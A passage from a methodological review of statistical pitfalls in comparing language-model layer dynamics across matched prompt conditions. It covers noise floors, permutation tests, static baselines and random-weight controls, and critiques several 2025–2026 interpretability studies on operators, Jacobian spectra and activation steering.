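The states {−1, 2} and {−2, 1} fit the second view better. Each condition has one state on each branch of the function, and the average derivative is 1.5 in both. The fitted slopes differ only because least squares gives more weight to the state with the larger magnitude, which lies on the doubling branch in the task condition and on the copying branch in the control condition. Comparing averaged Jacobians as well as fitted operators would reveal this.

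A researcher can state whether a difference between conditions comes from the region or from the context, and whether it is larger than the differences between two versions of the same condition. No statistical test can decide how to use the word "computation". Separating the region from the context requires recording attention's output and fitting it as an input, as in DMD with control. *BRAID* (2025), a method for modeling brain activity together with behaviour, uses measured external inputs for the same purpose.

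### Matching the prompts

If the task prompts are longer than the control prompts or end on a different word, the fitted operators may differ for that reason alone. Matching the number of tokens, the vocabulary and the token at which the researcher reads the state rules out these explanations.

A state's position in the text can confound a comparison even when the research question seems unrelated to position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate hidden states that lead to success on a task from those that do not. A probe could score well by inferring a state's position and predicting the success rate there. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with an average AUROC gain of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for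 Qwen 2.5 7B.

Another safeguard is a condition where the effect should be absent. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added a vector representing a concept to the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B at one sentence, then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. With strong injections at the first layer, adjusted accuracy reached 97.3%, compared with 50% for chance.

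They then made the same injections but asked questions whose answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. In the strongest first-layer setting, the injection raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.22, compared with 3.19 for the original question. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, which shows that the injection made the model more likely to answer "yes" regardless of the correct answer.

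Hahami and colleagues used a better question, asking the model which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. They asked it twice, swapping the strengths the second time, so that neither a general shift towards "yes" nor a preference for one position could produce both right answers. Accuracy still reached 83% in early layers. The same principle applies to layer-wise comparisons, where a forced choice between two matched prompts cancels any shift that affects both.

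### The noise floor

Randomly splitting one condition's prompts in half and fitting an operator to each half gives the noise floor, which is the distance expected between the two operators from sampling error alone. The halves must be the same size as the samples compared between conditions. If each condition has 400 prompts, an operator fitted to 200 of them has errors about 1.4 times as large as one fitted to all 400, so using halves for the noise floor and full sets for the comparison between conditions makes the noise floor too high.

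When the distance between two matrices is the norm of their difference, the squares of the true distance and the sampling noise add. If the true distance is 4 and the noise floor is 3, the measured distance will typically be about 5, because 4² + 3² = 5². Subtracting the squared noise floor from the squared measured distance and taking the square root recovers the true distance. This correction does not apply to distances that involve a search for the best alignment.

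The halves must also be independent. Dhor and Chen drew theirs from separate source texts, because randomly splitting individual hidden states can put states from the same text in both halves and make the noise floor too low. In a set of arithmetic prompts, different wordings of the same sum should stay in the same half.

Kayal and Dashti split the 100 prompts from each of the 57 subjects into two halves and fitted an operator to each half. They then looked for the closest match between the first-half and second-half operators. In Qwen2.5-3B, 97% of subjects matched their own other half, compared with about 2% expected by chance. The operators are therefore reproducible, but the two halves of a subject also share its vocabulary, so this test does not show that the model processes the subjects differently.

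A distance above the noise floor can still have a trivial cause. Dhor and Chen's eigenvalue test, for instance, distinguished copies of one architecture that differed only in random seed, with even the closest two 4.64 times the noise floor apart. They explain that the noise floor covers only sampling error, while choosing the observables separately for each model adds an error that does not shrink with more data. They propose calibrating against the distances between seed copies instead. For two conditions of one network, the equivalent baseline is the distance between two wordings of the same task.

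### Shuffling the condition labels

A permutation test checks whether random splits of the same prompts would differ as much as the task and control groups do. The researcher shuffles the task and control labels, refits the operators and recalculates the distance between them, usually about a thousand times. If none of 999 shuffles gives a distance as large as the original, the p-value is 1/1000.

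With matched pairs, a permutation test should swap the condition labels within each pair, so that both groups still contain one version of every prompt. Five pairs allow 32 combinations of swaps. Swapping the labels in every pair leaves the distance between the groups unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

A control that shuffles labels must keep related labels together. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses one label for each token, and its control shuffles whole sequences of labels between texts instead of shuffling individual labels. On a parity task where chance was 50%, average control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%.

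Random labels can also be used to test probes, an approach Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each distinct word a random label and trained a probe to predict it. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so high accuracy suggests that the probe is powerful enough to memorize them. They therefore scored each probe by subtracting its accuracy on the random task from its accuracy on the real one.

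This difference corrects for the probe's power, but it also depends on how easily the probe can identify words from the hidden states. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on such a random task dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights.

A label-shuffling test does not remove a confound. If every task prompt contains "then" and every control prompt contains "Ann", the test can show that the groups differ, but not whether the difference comes from those words or from the computation.

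### Breaking the link between layers

A fitted operator should capture which state follows which. To test this, a researcher can keep all the states at both layers but pair each earlier state with a later state from another prompt. If the distance between conditions stays the same, it does not depend on the true pairing.

In a residual network, randomly pairing inputs with outputs is too weak a null model, because even copying the input unchanged would beat it. Suppose a layer doubles its input and the states are −1, 0 and 1. The true slope is 2, copying gives a slope of 1, and random pairing gives an average slope of 0. A stricter null model keeps each state but shuffles the updates across prompts. Its average slope is 1, so the fitted operator has to do better than the identity map.

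Neuroscientists have faced the same difficulty when looking for rotations in the joint activity of neurons. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* notes that a search for rotations in enough dimensions may find them by chance. The study therefore compared its recordings with artificial "surrogate" data that had the same averages and the same correlations across time, neurons and conditions. A real rotation should be stronger than those in the surrogates.

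Simple shuffles may not preserve enough of these features. According to *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, shuffling time points preserves the number of dimensions in the data but destroys the data's smoothness over time, while shuffling conditions does the reverse. Both features limit how fast a representation can change. In a neural network, smoothness over time corresponds to the continuity of the residual stream across layers.

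The number of recorded signals also affects whether a result is significant. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* compared neural recordings with 1,000 surrogate datasets. Rotations were significant in the full set of neurons, but not in a smaller sample that matched the number of muscle signals. Comparisons between conditions should therefore use the same number of directions and prompts in each condition.

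### Static baselines

A static baseline tests whether the positions of the hidden states alone would give the same result. The baseline can be the distance between the average states of the two conditions, the angles between the main directions in which the states vary, or a classifier trained on single states. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not include one in their study of 57 subjects.

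The baseline has to be tested on the same question as the dynamical measure. For example, if researchers use the measure to sort subjects into groups, they should use the baseline to sort the same subjects. If both do equally well, the fitted operators may still describe the layers correctly, but the sorting did not require them.

### Untrained networks

Running the same prompts through a network with random weights tests whether a difference between task conditions depends on training. Different words produce different hidden states even in a random network, and the architecture alone can produce a striking pattern, as it did in the Jacobians of the untrained OLMo checkpoint.

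*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) found the same problem with sparse autoencoders. In many settings, common quality scores were similar for trained and random Pythia models. The paper recommends random networks as a routine baseline.

Random networks may have states of very different lengths, so it is best to compare each network's distance with its own noise floor. An effect that appears only after training could still reflect the learned meaning of a word rather than the computation under study.

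### Predicting one condition from the other

Two matrices can be far apart because they differ in directions along which the states have only small components. To test whether the difference matters, a researcher can fit an operator to one condition and use it to predict the steps of the other.

In the example with slopes of 1.8 and 1.2, the difference between the control and task operators matters for prediction. The control operator predicts the control states with a squared error of 0.80. The task operator's error on the same states is 2.60, which is worse than the identity's 1.00.

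Linear fits can differ between two conditions even when the layer applies the same function in both. For example, if one condition's states are positive and the other's are negative, a single function with one slope for positive numbers and another for the rest can predict both perfectly. A stricter test fits one flexible function to both conditions, then adds the condition label as an extra input. If the label improves predictions on new prompts, the recorded state is missing something, most likely context from other tokens. If it does not, the linear fits differ because the two conditions' states lie in different places.

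### Counting prompts instead of hidden states

A study with 100 prompts and 32 layers has 3,200 hidden states, but states from the same prompt resemble one another. If any two states from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, averaging all 3,200 is only about as precise as averaging 194 independent states. The prompt is therefore the unit of analysis. Dhor and Chen calculated their uncertainties by resampling whole texts, which accounts for this dependence.

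Distances between conditions are not independent either, because each of the 57 subjects appears in 56 of them. Kayal and Dashti used a Mantel test, which shuffles the subjects instead of the individual distances. The distances between their operators had a rank correlation of 0.20 with distances in meaning between the subjects' names. The p-value was 0.0002, the smallest that 5,000 shuffles can give. This correlation is weak, accounting for only 4% of the variation in the ranks.

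Counting repeated runs of the same prompt as independent samples is pseudoreplication. Repeating an identical forward pass adds no information. If the model samples its output, the runs differ, but they show only how the model responds to that prompt. Ten runs on each of three prompts are therefore a sample of three prompts, not 30.

### Testing many layers

If no layer has a real effect, testing 32 layers at a threshold of 0.05 produces 1.6 false positives on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 81%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0016. This is stricter than necessary because neighbouring layers tend to give similar results.

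A permutation test can account for the similarity between layers. For each shuffle of the labels, the researcher records the largest distance at any layer, then compares each distance from the unshuffled data with these maxima. Dividing each distance by its layer's noise floor before taking the maximum prevents late layers from dominating because their states have larger norms. If the researcher tries several distance measures or ranks, the maximum must include those as well.

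Choosing the settings in advance is safer. Before one of their experiments, Dhor and Chen predicted that their own observables would be the closest to invariant, followed by random ones and then those taken from sparse autoencoders. They expected clear agreement in at least 80% of 75 settings, but found it in only 49%. The result depended on how they selected features from the autoencoders, which reporting a single selection rule would have hidden. Choosing the most active features supported the prediction, while choosing the most variable ones reversed the comparison with their own observables.

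### Too few prompts for the width of the state

When there are fewer prompts than coordinates, many matrices fit the data perfectly, and the usual least-squares software returns the one with the smallest norm. That matrix maps every direction orthogonal to the data to zero. As a result, the fitted matrices can differ between conditions even when the layer performs the same computation in both.

Suppose the layer is the identity, the only task state is (1, 0) and the only control state is (0, 1). The fitted operators are diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1), which are 1.41 apart even though the layer leaves every state unchanged in both conditions. With 1,000 randomly scattered prompts per condition and 4,096 coordinates, this effect produces a distance of about 39. It would be similar between two random halves of one condition, which is one reason to measure the noise floor.

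Reducing the states to a few dozen directions, chosen from both conditions together, solves most of this problem. The attention output needs the same reduction. Dhor and Chen kept 64 of Qwen3-8B's 4,096 directions, because using all of them would have left about 1.5 samples per parameter and made the estimated eigenvalues meaningless.

### Reasoning and repetition in GPT-2-medium

*Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (Ugail and Howard, 2026) illustrates how several of these problems can arise in one study. It compares text generation under five conditions in GPT-2-medium, which has 24 layers and 1,024-dimensional hidden states. Its time axis is the sequence of generated tokens, not the layers, but the same statistical problems apply.

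Prompts in the reasoning condition asked for proofs, plans or solutions to puzzles, while those in the repetition condition asked the model to repeat a word or phrase. The other three conditions also used the reasoning prompts. One raised the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random. Another removed 12 of the 16 attention heads in each of blocks 20 to 23. The last added random noise to the weights of those blocks.

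Each condition had 15 trials of 256 generated tokens. At every token, the researchers recorded 32 coordinates from each of blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10, which gave 128 time series per trial. They then calculated two quantities:

- The Hurst exponent H measures how long fluctuations persist. It is 0.5 for unrelated successive values and higher for persistent trends. A scoring function rewards values near 0.7, which they took from recordings of awake brains.
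- Metastability M measures how much the synchrony between coordinates varies over time, for fluctuations that repeat every 7 to 20 tokens.

The composite index is the average of the two scores after each has been rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over all 75 trials.

| Condition | Temperature | H | M | Composite index (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1.0 | 0.721 | 0.041 | 0.411 ± 0.077 |
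| Repetition | 0.7 | 0.672 | 0.039 | −0.575 ± 0.098 |
| High temperature | 2.5 | 0.691 | 0.040 | −0.194 ± 0.063 |
| Attention heads removed | 1.0 | 0.722 | 0.039 | 0.167 ± 0.088 |
| Noise in the weights | 1.0 | 0.717 | 0.040 | 0.191 ± 0.078 |

A test across all five conditions was significant (F = 3.75, p = 0.008). After correction for multiple comparisons, reasoning differed significantly from high-temperature sampling, but not from repetition (uncorrected p = 0.026) or either kind of damage. The abstract nevertheless describes the index as consistently higher for reasoning than for the other conditions.

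The reported test statistics do not match the table of means and standard errors. The table implies a t-value of about 7.9 for reasoning against repetition and an F-value of about 22.6, but the paper reports 2.48 and 3.75. The spread of the individual trials, which the paper also reports, agrees better with the table. The difference between conditions may therefore be statistically stronger than Ugail and Howard claim, but its cause would still be unclear.

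The reasoning and repetition conditions differed in prompt, temperature and the text produced. Ugail and Howard acknowledge that varied vocabulary, random output and regular repetition could each affect the index, so the result cannot be attributed to reasoning itself. They recommend controls with equally random output.

Information within a forward pass flows only from earlier blocks to later ones, so the damage to blocks 20 to 23 could affect the recordings from blocks 1 to 10 only by changing which tokens the model generated and then read back. Ugail and Howard describe these effects as propagated changes and suggest recording the damaged blocks too. Temperature also acts only through the choice of tokens. If the undamaged model read the texts from these three conditions, its early blocks would go through the same states as in the recordings. The only significant pairwise difference is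 therefore due to differences between the texts.

Each condition's 15 trials used prompts drawn at random, with replacement, from a list of ten, so a typical condition contained about eight distinct prompts. The researchers acknowledge that repeated prompts are not independent samples and recommend a statistical model that accounts for the prompt.

The paper also tests whether the results depend on the choice of blocks. For blocks 1 and 4 alone, the index was 0.444 with attention heads removed and 0.196 for reasoning. The paper discusses this exception, but elsewhere states that reasoning had the highest index in every subset of blocks.

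A null model would have helped interpret the metastability values, M. If the 128 coordinates fluctuated with unrelated random phases, M would be about √(2 − π/2) / √256 = 0.041. The measured averages were 0.039 to 0.041, so they provide no evidence of coordination beyond chance. A null model could be built from the real data by shifting each coordinate's series by a different number of tokens, which keeps each coordinate's own fluctuations but breaks the relations between coordinates.

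### An illustrative design for addition and copying

The following hypothetical experiment tests whether any layer of a 32-layer language model behaves differently when the model adds two numbers than when it copies one of them.

**Prompts.** Each set starts with two two-digit numbers whose sum is below 100, which allows 3,240 ordered pairs. For 14 and 23, the first template gives five prompts:

| Version | First sentence | Answer |
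|---|---|---|
| Addition | Tom had 14 pears and then bought 23 more. | 37 |
| Addition, other wording | Tom had 14 pears and also bought 23 more. | 37 |
| Copying, same numbers | Tom had 14 pears and Ann bought 23 more. | 14 |
| Copying, other name | Tom had 14 pears and Sue bought 23 more. | 14 |
| Copying, same answer | Tom had 37 pears and Ann bought 23 more. | 37 |

All five prompts continue with "The number of pears Tom has now is". No single copying prompt can match both the numbers and the answer of the addition prompt, so the design includes one that matches the numbers and one that matches the answer. A real effect of addition should appear in comparisons with both.

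In a second template, only the question differs between conditions. After "Tom has 14 pears and Ann has 23 pears", the prompt ends with either "The number of pears they have is" or "The number of pears he has is". Both names now appear in both conditions, so the presence of a second person cannot explain a difference between them.

Names and objects vary between sets but not within them. The researcher checks that all versions of a template have the same number of tokens, and keeps only sets for which the model answers every version correctly. The researcher uses 400 of these sets to choose the settings and another 800 for the tests.

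**Fitting.** At the last token, the researcher records the hidden state before and after each layer, and the attention output. The first 400 sets, with both conditions pooled, determine 40 directions for the states and 20 for the attention output at each layer. These directions then stay fixed. Each operator predicts the layer's update from the 60 coordinates along these directions and a constant. Fitting an operator to half of the test sets gives 400 prompts for estimating 61 coefficients per output direction.

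**Comparison.** The distance between two operators is the typical difference between their predictions over the pooled states, without alignment and divided by the layer's noise floor. The researcher then runs these checks:

1. Compare the distance between addition and copying with the distances between "then" and "also" and between "Ann" and "Sue". These show how much changing a word matters when the computation stays the same.
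2. Swap the condition labels within sets 999 times, refit the operators, and record the largest distance over all 32 layers each time.
3. Shuffle the updates among the prompts of each condition. Any distance that remains above the noise floor comes from a difference in the average update, not from how the update depends on the state.
4. Repeat the analysis in a network with random weights.

To separate the effect of region from that of context, the researcher can combine the state from an addition prompt with the attention output from the paired copying prompt, and vice versa, then run the layer's feed-forward network on each combination. If the difference between the operators changes with the attention output, it comes mainly from the context. Some of these combinations may never occur naturally, so this result needs more caution than the others.

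**Final test.** The researcher uses the first 400 sets to choose the layer with the largest distance in the first template, which avoids testing all 32 layers again. For each of the 800 test sets, the researcher then uses the two operators from the first template to identify the addition prompt in the second. The researcher tries both ways of assigning the two prompts to the two operators and picks the one with the smaller total prediction error. Each assignment uses both operators once, so an operator that predicts everything better does not bias the choice.

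Guessing would be right in 50% of sets, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. The static baseline makes the same choice from the hidden states alone, by picking the prompt whose state lies further in the direction from the first template's average copying state to its average addition state. The operators need to be more accurate than this baseline as well as chance. If they beat only chance, the positions of the states are enough to tell addition from copying.

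## What comparisons between conditions have found, and whether interventions confirm it

No published study appears to include an experiment like the one on addition and copying. Studies that measure layer-wise dynamics have mostly compared loosely matched texts without changing anything inside the network. Studies that use closely matched prompts and interventions have mostly looked at where hidden states lie at a given layer rather than how they move between layers.

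### Operators for 57 subjects

Kayal and Dashti made the largest comparison, measuring the principal angles between the leading modes of their operators for 57 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models that ranges from school geography to professional medicine. If the modes depend on a text's topic, the angles between related subjects should be small.

MMLU sorts its 57 subjects into science and technology (18 subjects), humanities (13), social sciences (12) and other (14). In Qwen2.5-3B, 41 subjects had a nearest neighbour from the same category, a "purity" of 0.72, compared with 0.24 by chance. Kayal and Dashti also used a separate language model to measure how similar the subjects' names were in meaning. For 75% of subjects, at least one of the three nearest neighbours by modes was also among the three nearest by name, compared with 16% by chance.

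They repeated the analysis in six other models:

| Model | Subjects that match their own other half | Nearest neighbour in the same category | At least one shared neighbour by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
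| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Chance | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The pattern is not specific to one model. Across the seven models, agreement with the names also rose with the model's MMLU score (a rank correlation of 0.93). Kayal and Dashti treat this relationship only as a hypothesis, because the sample is small and the result depends heavily on the weakest model, Llama 3.2 1B. They did not test whether different models assign similar modes to the same subject.

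### How much of the change the operators explain

In Qwen2.5-3B, the operators had an error of 0.190, compared with 0.245 for the identity baseline, so they account for about 40% of the squared layer-to-layer change. The share ranged from 36% to 44% across the five subjects with a baseline. These estimates are rough because they come from squaring average errors rather than averaging squared errors. Kayal and Dashti also don't mention holding out any prompts from the fit, so the share could be lower on new prompts.

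The operator therefore leaves about 60% of the squared change unexplained. Some of that may be nonlinear, and some may lie outside the 100 directions available to the operator. Another part must come from using one matrix for 36 layers that have different weights. An operator with this much error can still differ reliably between subjects, but it is weak evidence of how the model processes them.

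### Whether position alone would sort the subjects

Different subjects use different words, so their hidden states lie in different places. Kayal and Dashti did not test a static baseline, and they acknowledge that one might sort the subjects equally well.

One of their own results makes this likely, because all 100 modes sorted the subjects as well as the leading 50 did. Together, the 100 modes span every state that the operator can output. If the layers left every state unchanged, that span would be exactly the subspace spanned by the 100 directions in which the subject's hidden states are largest, which is a purely static quantity. In the middle layers, the change at each step is small compared with the states themselves, so the two subspaces are probably similar.

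Using a small number of modes gave lower purity, at 0.44 with one mode, 0.65 with ten and 0.72 with 30. Kayal and Dashti conclude that information about the subject is spread over many directions. Such information would also be spread over the words in a text.

### The quantitative subjects

Kayal and Dashti found that some subjects with dissimilar names had similar modes. Machine learning's three nearest neighbours were college computer science, econometrics and computer security, and it was among the three nearest neighbours of each. In a two-dimensional plot, these four subjects formed one cluster with statistics and economics. Kayal and Dashti suggest that the model may apply a shared quantitative computation to these subjects.

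However, the third-nearest neighbour of computer security was public relations, which involves little quantitative reasoning. If the cluster reflected quantitative reasoning, it should also include mathematics, but pure mathematics was separate from the cluster in the plot. College mathematics was among the nearest subjects to college computer science when subjects were compared by name, but not when they were compared by modes. A simpler explanation is that the clustered subjects share a style of question or a technical vocabulary that their names don't show.

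Separating these explanations would require questions with the same vocabulary and format that differ only in whether they involve calculation. Kayal and Dashti did not have such questions, since MMLU was not designed with matched conditions. They also did not change the hidden states along any of the modes, so they state that they cannot tell whether the model relies on these directions. All their prompts were in English, and they tested no instruction-tuned models.

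### Similar spectra for 30 prompts

A study of Pythia-410M seems to support the opposite conclusion. Chae (2026), in *Infrared Organization and Critical Cognitive Field Formation in Transformer Dynamics*, calculated the Jacobian of the step from layer 10 to layer 11 for 30 prompts. The model has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers. Chae treated the hidden states of each prompt's first 24 tokens as one vector, so each Jacobian had 24,576 eigenvalues.

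Chae converted each eigenvalue ζ into a relaxation rate, λ = −log |ζ|. An eigenvalue of 1 has a rate of 0, so the layer preserves that direction, while an eigenvalue of 0.5 has a rate of 0.69. Histograms of the positive rates looked nearly the same for all 30 prompts and differed noticeably only at the slowest rates, where there were few eigenvalues. Chae concludes that the distribution is a property of the network and does not identify the prompt.

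The histograms also changed little with prompt length. Chae compared prompts of 8, 16, 24 and 28 tokens, and the average correlation between the logarithms of the histograms was 0.988. Chae takes this as a sign that larger samples converge on one collective spectrum.

The structure of the Jacobian offers a more mundane explanation. In Pythia, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the Jacobian has zeros wherever a later token would affect an earlier one. Suppose there are two tokens with one coordinate each, and the Jacobian has rows (0.9, 0) and (5, 0.5). The eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5 regardless of the value in place of the 5, but changing the 5 to 0 reduces the largest singular value from 5.1 to 0.9.

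The same holds with 1,024 coordinates per token. The eigenvalues of the whole matrix are those of each token's own Jacobian, so a histogram for a 24-token prompt pools 24 spectra. Pooling more spectra makes the histogram smoother and more stable regardless of what the model does. It also makes prompts look more alike than their individual tokens do. The influence of one token on another often distinguishes a task from its control, but it affects the eigenvalues only indirectly, by changing how each token responds to a change in itself.

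Chae interprets the results through his own Cognitive Field Theory, which describes cognition in terms of statistical physics. An important piece of evidence for the theory is that the density of slow rates stayed almost flat throughout training, following a power law with an exponent between −0.14 and −0.05. But any smooth distribution of eigenvalue sizes around 1 gives a nearly flat density close to λ = 0, and therefore an exponent near 0. The similarity between prompts doesn't depend on this theory.

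### Different directions, similar growth rates

The two studies don't necessarily disagree, because they measure different things. Kayal and Dashti's distance compares the directions of the modes, while Chae's histograms use only the sizes of the eigenvalues. As in the swapped-axes example, if a layer applied diag(2, 1) to texts about law and diag(1, 2) to texts about chemistry, the eigenvalues would match but the leading modes would be 90 degrees apart.

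This may be what happens in real models. Chae states that only the distribution of rates is shared across prompts, and that the individual eigenvalues and the eigenvectors still depend on the prompt. A shared distribution isn't surprising, since all prompts pass through the same weights and every layer adds a correction to the identity. The studies also agree that the start of the network is unusual. Chae found a clearly different spectrum for the step from layer 0 to layer 1, which is the step that Kayal and Dashti's operators predicted worst.

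The two studies' results are compatible but don't confirm each other, because one study measured derivatives at a single layer of a small model and the other fitted matrices to all the layers of larger ones. Chae did not group the prompts by subject, so his data can't show whether eigenvectors differ more between subjects than within them. Both measures would also miss a difference in rotation speed, such as between rotations of 30 and 60 degrees.

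Existing data could answer part of the question. Ostrow and colleagues calculated their 768 Jacobians from six texts in each of 16 datasets, including Python code, JavaScript, database queries and dialogues. Comparing these matrices would show whether two pieces of code share more of their leading directions than a piece of code and a dialogue do, and whether their singular values are equally similar. The comparison would be coarse with only six texts per dataset, and it would not separate the effect of the kind of text from the effect of the kind of computation.

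### Turning one prompt's states into another's

Interventions can test whether a difference between conditions affects what the model does. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave models the same text or image with two questions, A and B, such as whether there are people in an image and how many there are. They recorded the hidden state at the last input token and looked for a single map that turns the state under question A into the state under question B for every image.

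They tried five increasingly flexible kinds of map. They fitted each map on some of the images, then ran the model on new images with question A, replaced the state at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model answer. As an upper limit, they inserted the real state from question B at the same point. Everything else still came from the run with question A.

The study covered three language models and three vision-language models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, and six datasets of 1,000 to 1,920 texts or images. Cheng and Kriegeskorte scored the answers by keyword search and plotted the pooled scores without listing the values. Shifting every state by the same vector changed many answers. Each more flexible map brought the behaviour closer to the upper limit, and the clearest gap was between the shift and all the other maps.

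Their example outputs give a rough idea of the sizes. The table counts how often each map led to the same number of people as the real state from question B:

| Kind of map | What it can do | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 7 images | Qwen3-VL-8B, 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Add one fixed vector | 4 | 0 |
| Rigid, uniform scaling | Also rotate, reflect and resize the whole set | 6 | 2 |
| Rigid, separate scaling | Also stretch each axis by its own factor | 6 | 3 |
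| Affine | Apply any matrix, then add a vector | 7 | 5 |
| Nonlinear | Apply a small neural network | 7 | 5 |

Cheng and Kriegeskorte chose these images as illustrations, so the counts are not estimates of success rates. The counts do follow the same order as the pooled plots.

The maps ranked differently when the researchers measured how much of the change in hidden states each explained. Translation explained by far the most, especially in the early layers. The affine map added the next largest share, and the nonlinear map added very little.

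A shift can explain nearly all of a change and still get every answer wrong. Suppose two images have states 0 and 1 under question A, and 11 and 10 under question B. The average shift is 10, which predicts 10 and 11. The total squared change is 121 + 81 = 202 and the remaining squared error is 2, so the shift explains 99% of the squared change. But it gives each image the other image's state. A shift also preserves the distances between states, so it can't group images by the number of people in them if they weren't already grouped that way.

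The most informative example used an irrelevant source question, "What is the capital of France?" In LLaVA-OneVision, translation at layer 22 of 28 changed the answer from "Paris" to "two" for nearly every image. Translation therefore made the model give a count, but not the correct count for each image. The rigid map with uniform scaling gave the right kind of answer for individual images and matched the upper limit on five of seven. This suggests the last token's state already held some information about the number of people while the model was answering a question about France.

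Each map relates two conditions at one layer, so it describes a difference in position and supports only limited conclusions about computation. If one map worked at all layers, the two conditions would follow the same dynamics in different coordinates, a relationship called conjugacy. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted a separate map at each layer, which leaves this open.

The small advantage of the nonlinear map is also hard to interpret. Its neural network had a single hidden layer of 512 units, while hidden states in models such as Llama 3 8B have 4,096 numbers. A network with this bottleneck cannot reproduce every affine map, so it may have missed nonlinear structure that a larger one would find. Cheng and Kriegeskorte describe the nonlinear map's contribution as a lower bound.

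Finally, the comparison is between maps of different flexibility and does not include a shift of the same length in an unrelated direction, which would show how easily any large change at that layer alters the answer. The maps were also fitted to three paraphrases of question B to check whether they depended on the exact wording. In Llama 3 8B, the maps fitted to paraphrases explained the states for the original wording almost as well as maps fitted to it directly, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, this was true mainly in the deeper layers.

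### A 32-dimensional model of GPT-2

Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, tested whether a small linear model of the layer-wise dynamics could predict how much a change at any layer would affect the final state.

They used ten classification tasks, including sentiment, irony, hate speech and questions about a passage. For each task, the concept direction v(k) at layer k is the difference between the average last-token states of the two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, scaled to length 1. To find the gain of layer k, they added a small multiple of v(k) at that layer, measured the final state's movement along the final layer's concept direction, and divided that movement by the size of the multiple.

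To predict the gains, they calculated how each layer's Jacobian acts on the concept direction and 31 other directions into which changes along it tend to spread. They multiplied the resulting 32-by-32 matrices to predict how a change at layer k would reach the end of the network. They then measured the actual gains by adding and subtracting 0.1 times v(k) in the full model, on prompts not used for the prediction.

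| | GPT-2 | GPT-2-medium | GPT-2-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between predicted and measured gains | about 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.995 |
| Linear correlation | about 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.997 |

In GPT-2-large, the predictions were almost perfect for every task, so 32 well-chosen directions in the model's 1,280-dimensional hidden states were enough to follow a small change through the whole network. Nettasinghe and Joseph also conclude that larger models are easier to describe this way, but they tested only three sizes of one old model family, and the trend did not hold within every task.

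The experiment that produced the 0.995 correlation tests whether 32 directions suffice and whether a change of 0.1 is small enough for a linear approximation. For a small enough change, the measured gain equals the product of the full Jacobians by the chain rule, even if the network is strongly nonlinear. Holding the other tokens fixed introduces no error, because in GPT-2 earlier tokens cannot respond to a change in the last one. The correlation therefore does not show that one linear map describes the layer across many inputs, as a fitted DMD operator is supposed to.

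A straight-line baseline would also help. On some tasks the gain rose almost steadily with depth, so a straight line would correlate highly with the measurements too. On other tasks the gain had broad plateaus or several rises and falls, which a straight line could not match.

Nettasinghe and Joseph then used the predictions to decide how to spread an intervention over several layers. They define the energy of an intervention as the sum of the squared amounts added at each layer. If the gains are h, the cheapest way to move the final score by Δy is to add amounts in proportion to the gains:

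u = Δy · h / ‖h‖²

Suppose three layers have gains of 1, 2 and 2, and the score must move by 0.9. The lowest-energy way is to add 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 at the three layers, for an energy of 0.09. Adding the same amount at every layer requires 0.18 each and an energy of 0.097, and using only the last layer requires 0.45 and an energy of 0.20.

In GPT-2-large, the schedule based on the predictions needed the least energy or tied for the least for every task and target. Adding equal amounts at all layers generally needed more, often two to five times as much, and adding everything at the last layer often needed about ten times as much. This confirms that the predicted gains are accurate enough to be useful. But measuring the gains directly would lead to nearly the same schedule, so the result does not show that the 32-dimensional model is necessary.

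The layer with the largest gain differed between tasks, but each task also had its own concept direction. Two directions can have different gains in the same text, so the difference may come from the directions rather than from how the layers act on different kinds of text. To compare conditions, a researcher would have to add the same direction to a task prompt and to its matched control. Differences in the gain curve would then come from how the layers respond, which makes this method promising for the comparison that the other studies lack.

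### Swapping a claim's authority

*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) compares the most closely matched conditions. Each prompt made a false claim and asked a question about it. For example, a high-authority prompt stated that the grass is definitely purple, while a low-authority prompt called this an unverified rumour. The model could answer with the claim or with what it had learned in training. Qwen2.5-7B followed the claim far more often when the wording was confident.

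Shih and colleagues tested whether the model uses an internal sign of authority to make this choice. At each layer, they computed a direction as the difference between the average states for high-authority and low-authority prompts. They used only prompts with true claims, so the direction could not simply encode which answer the model was about to give. For each prompt with a false claim, they then swapped the component along this direction between the high-authority and low-authority versions. For example, if the direction is (1, 0) and the states are (7, 2) for high authority and (3, 1) for low authority, the swap changes the low-authority state to (7, 1).

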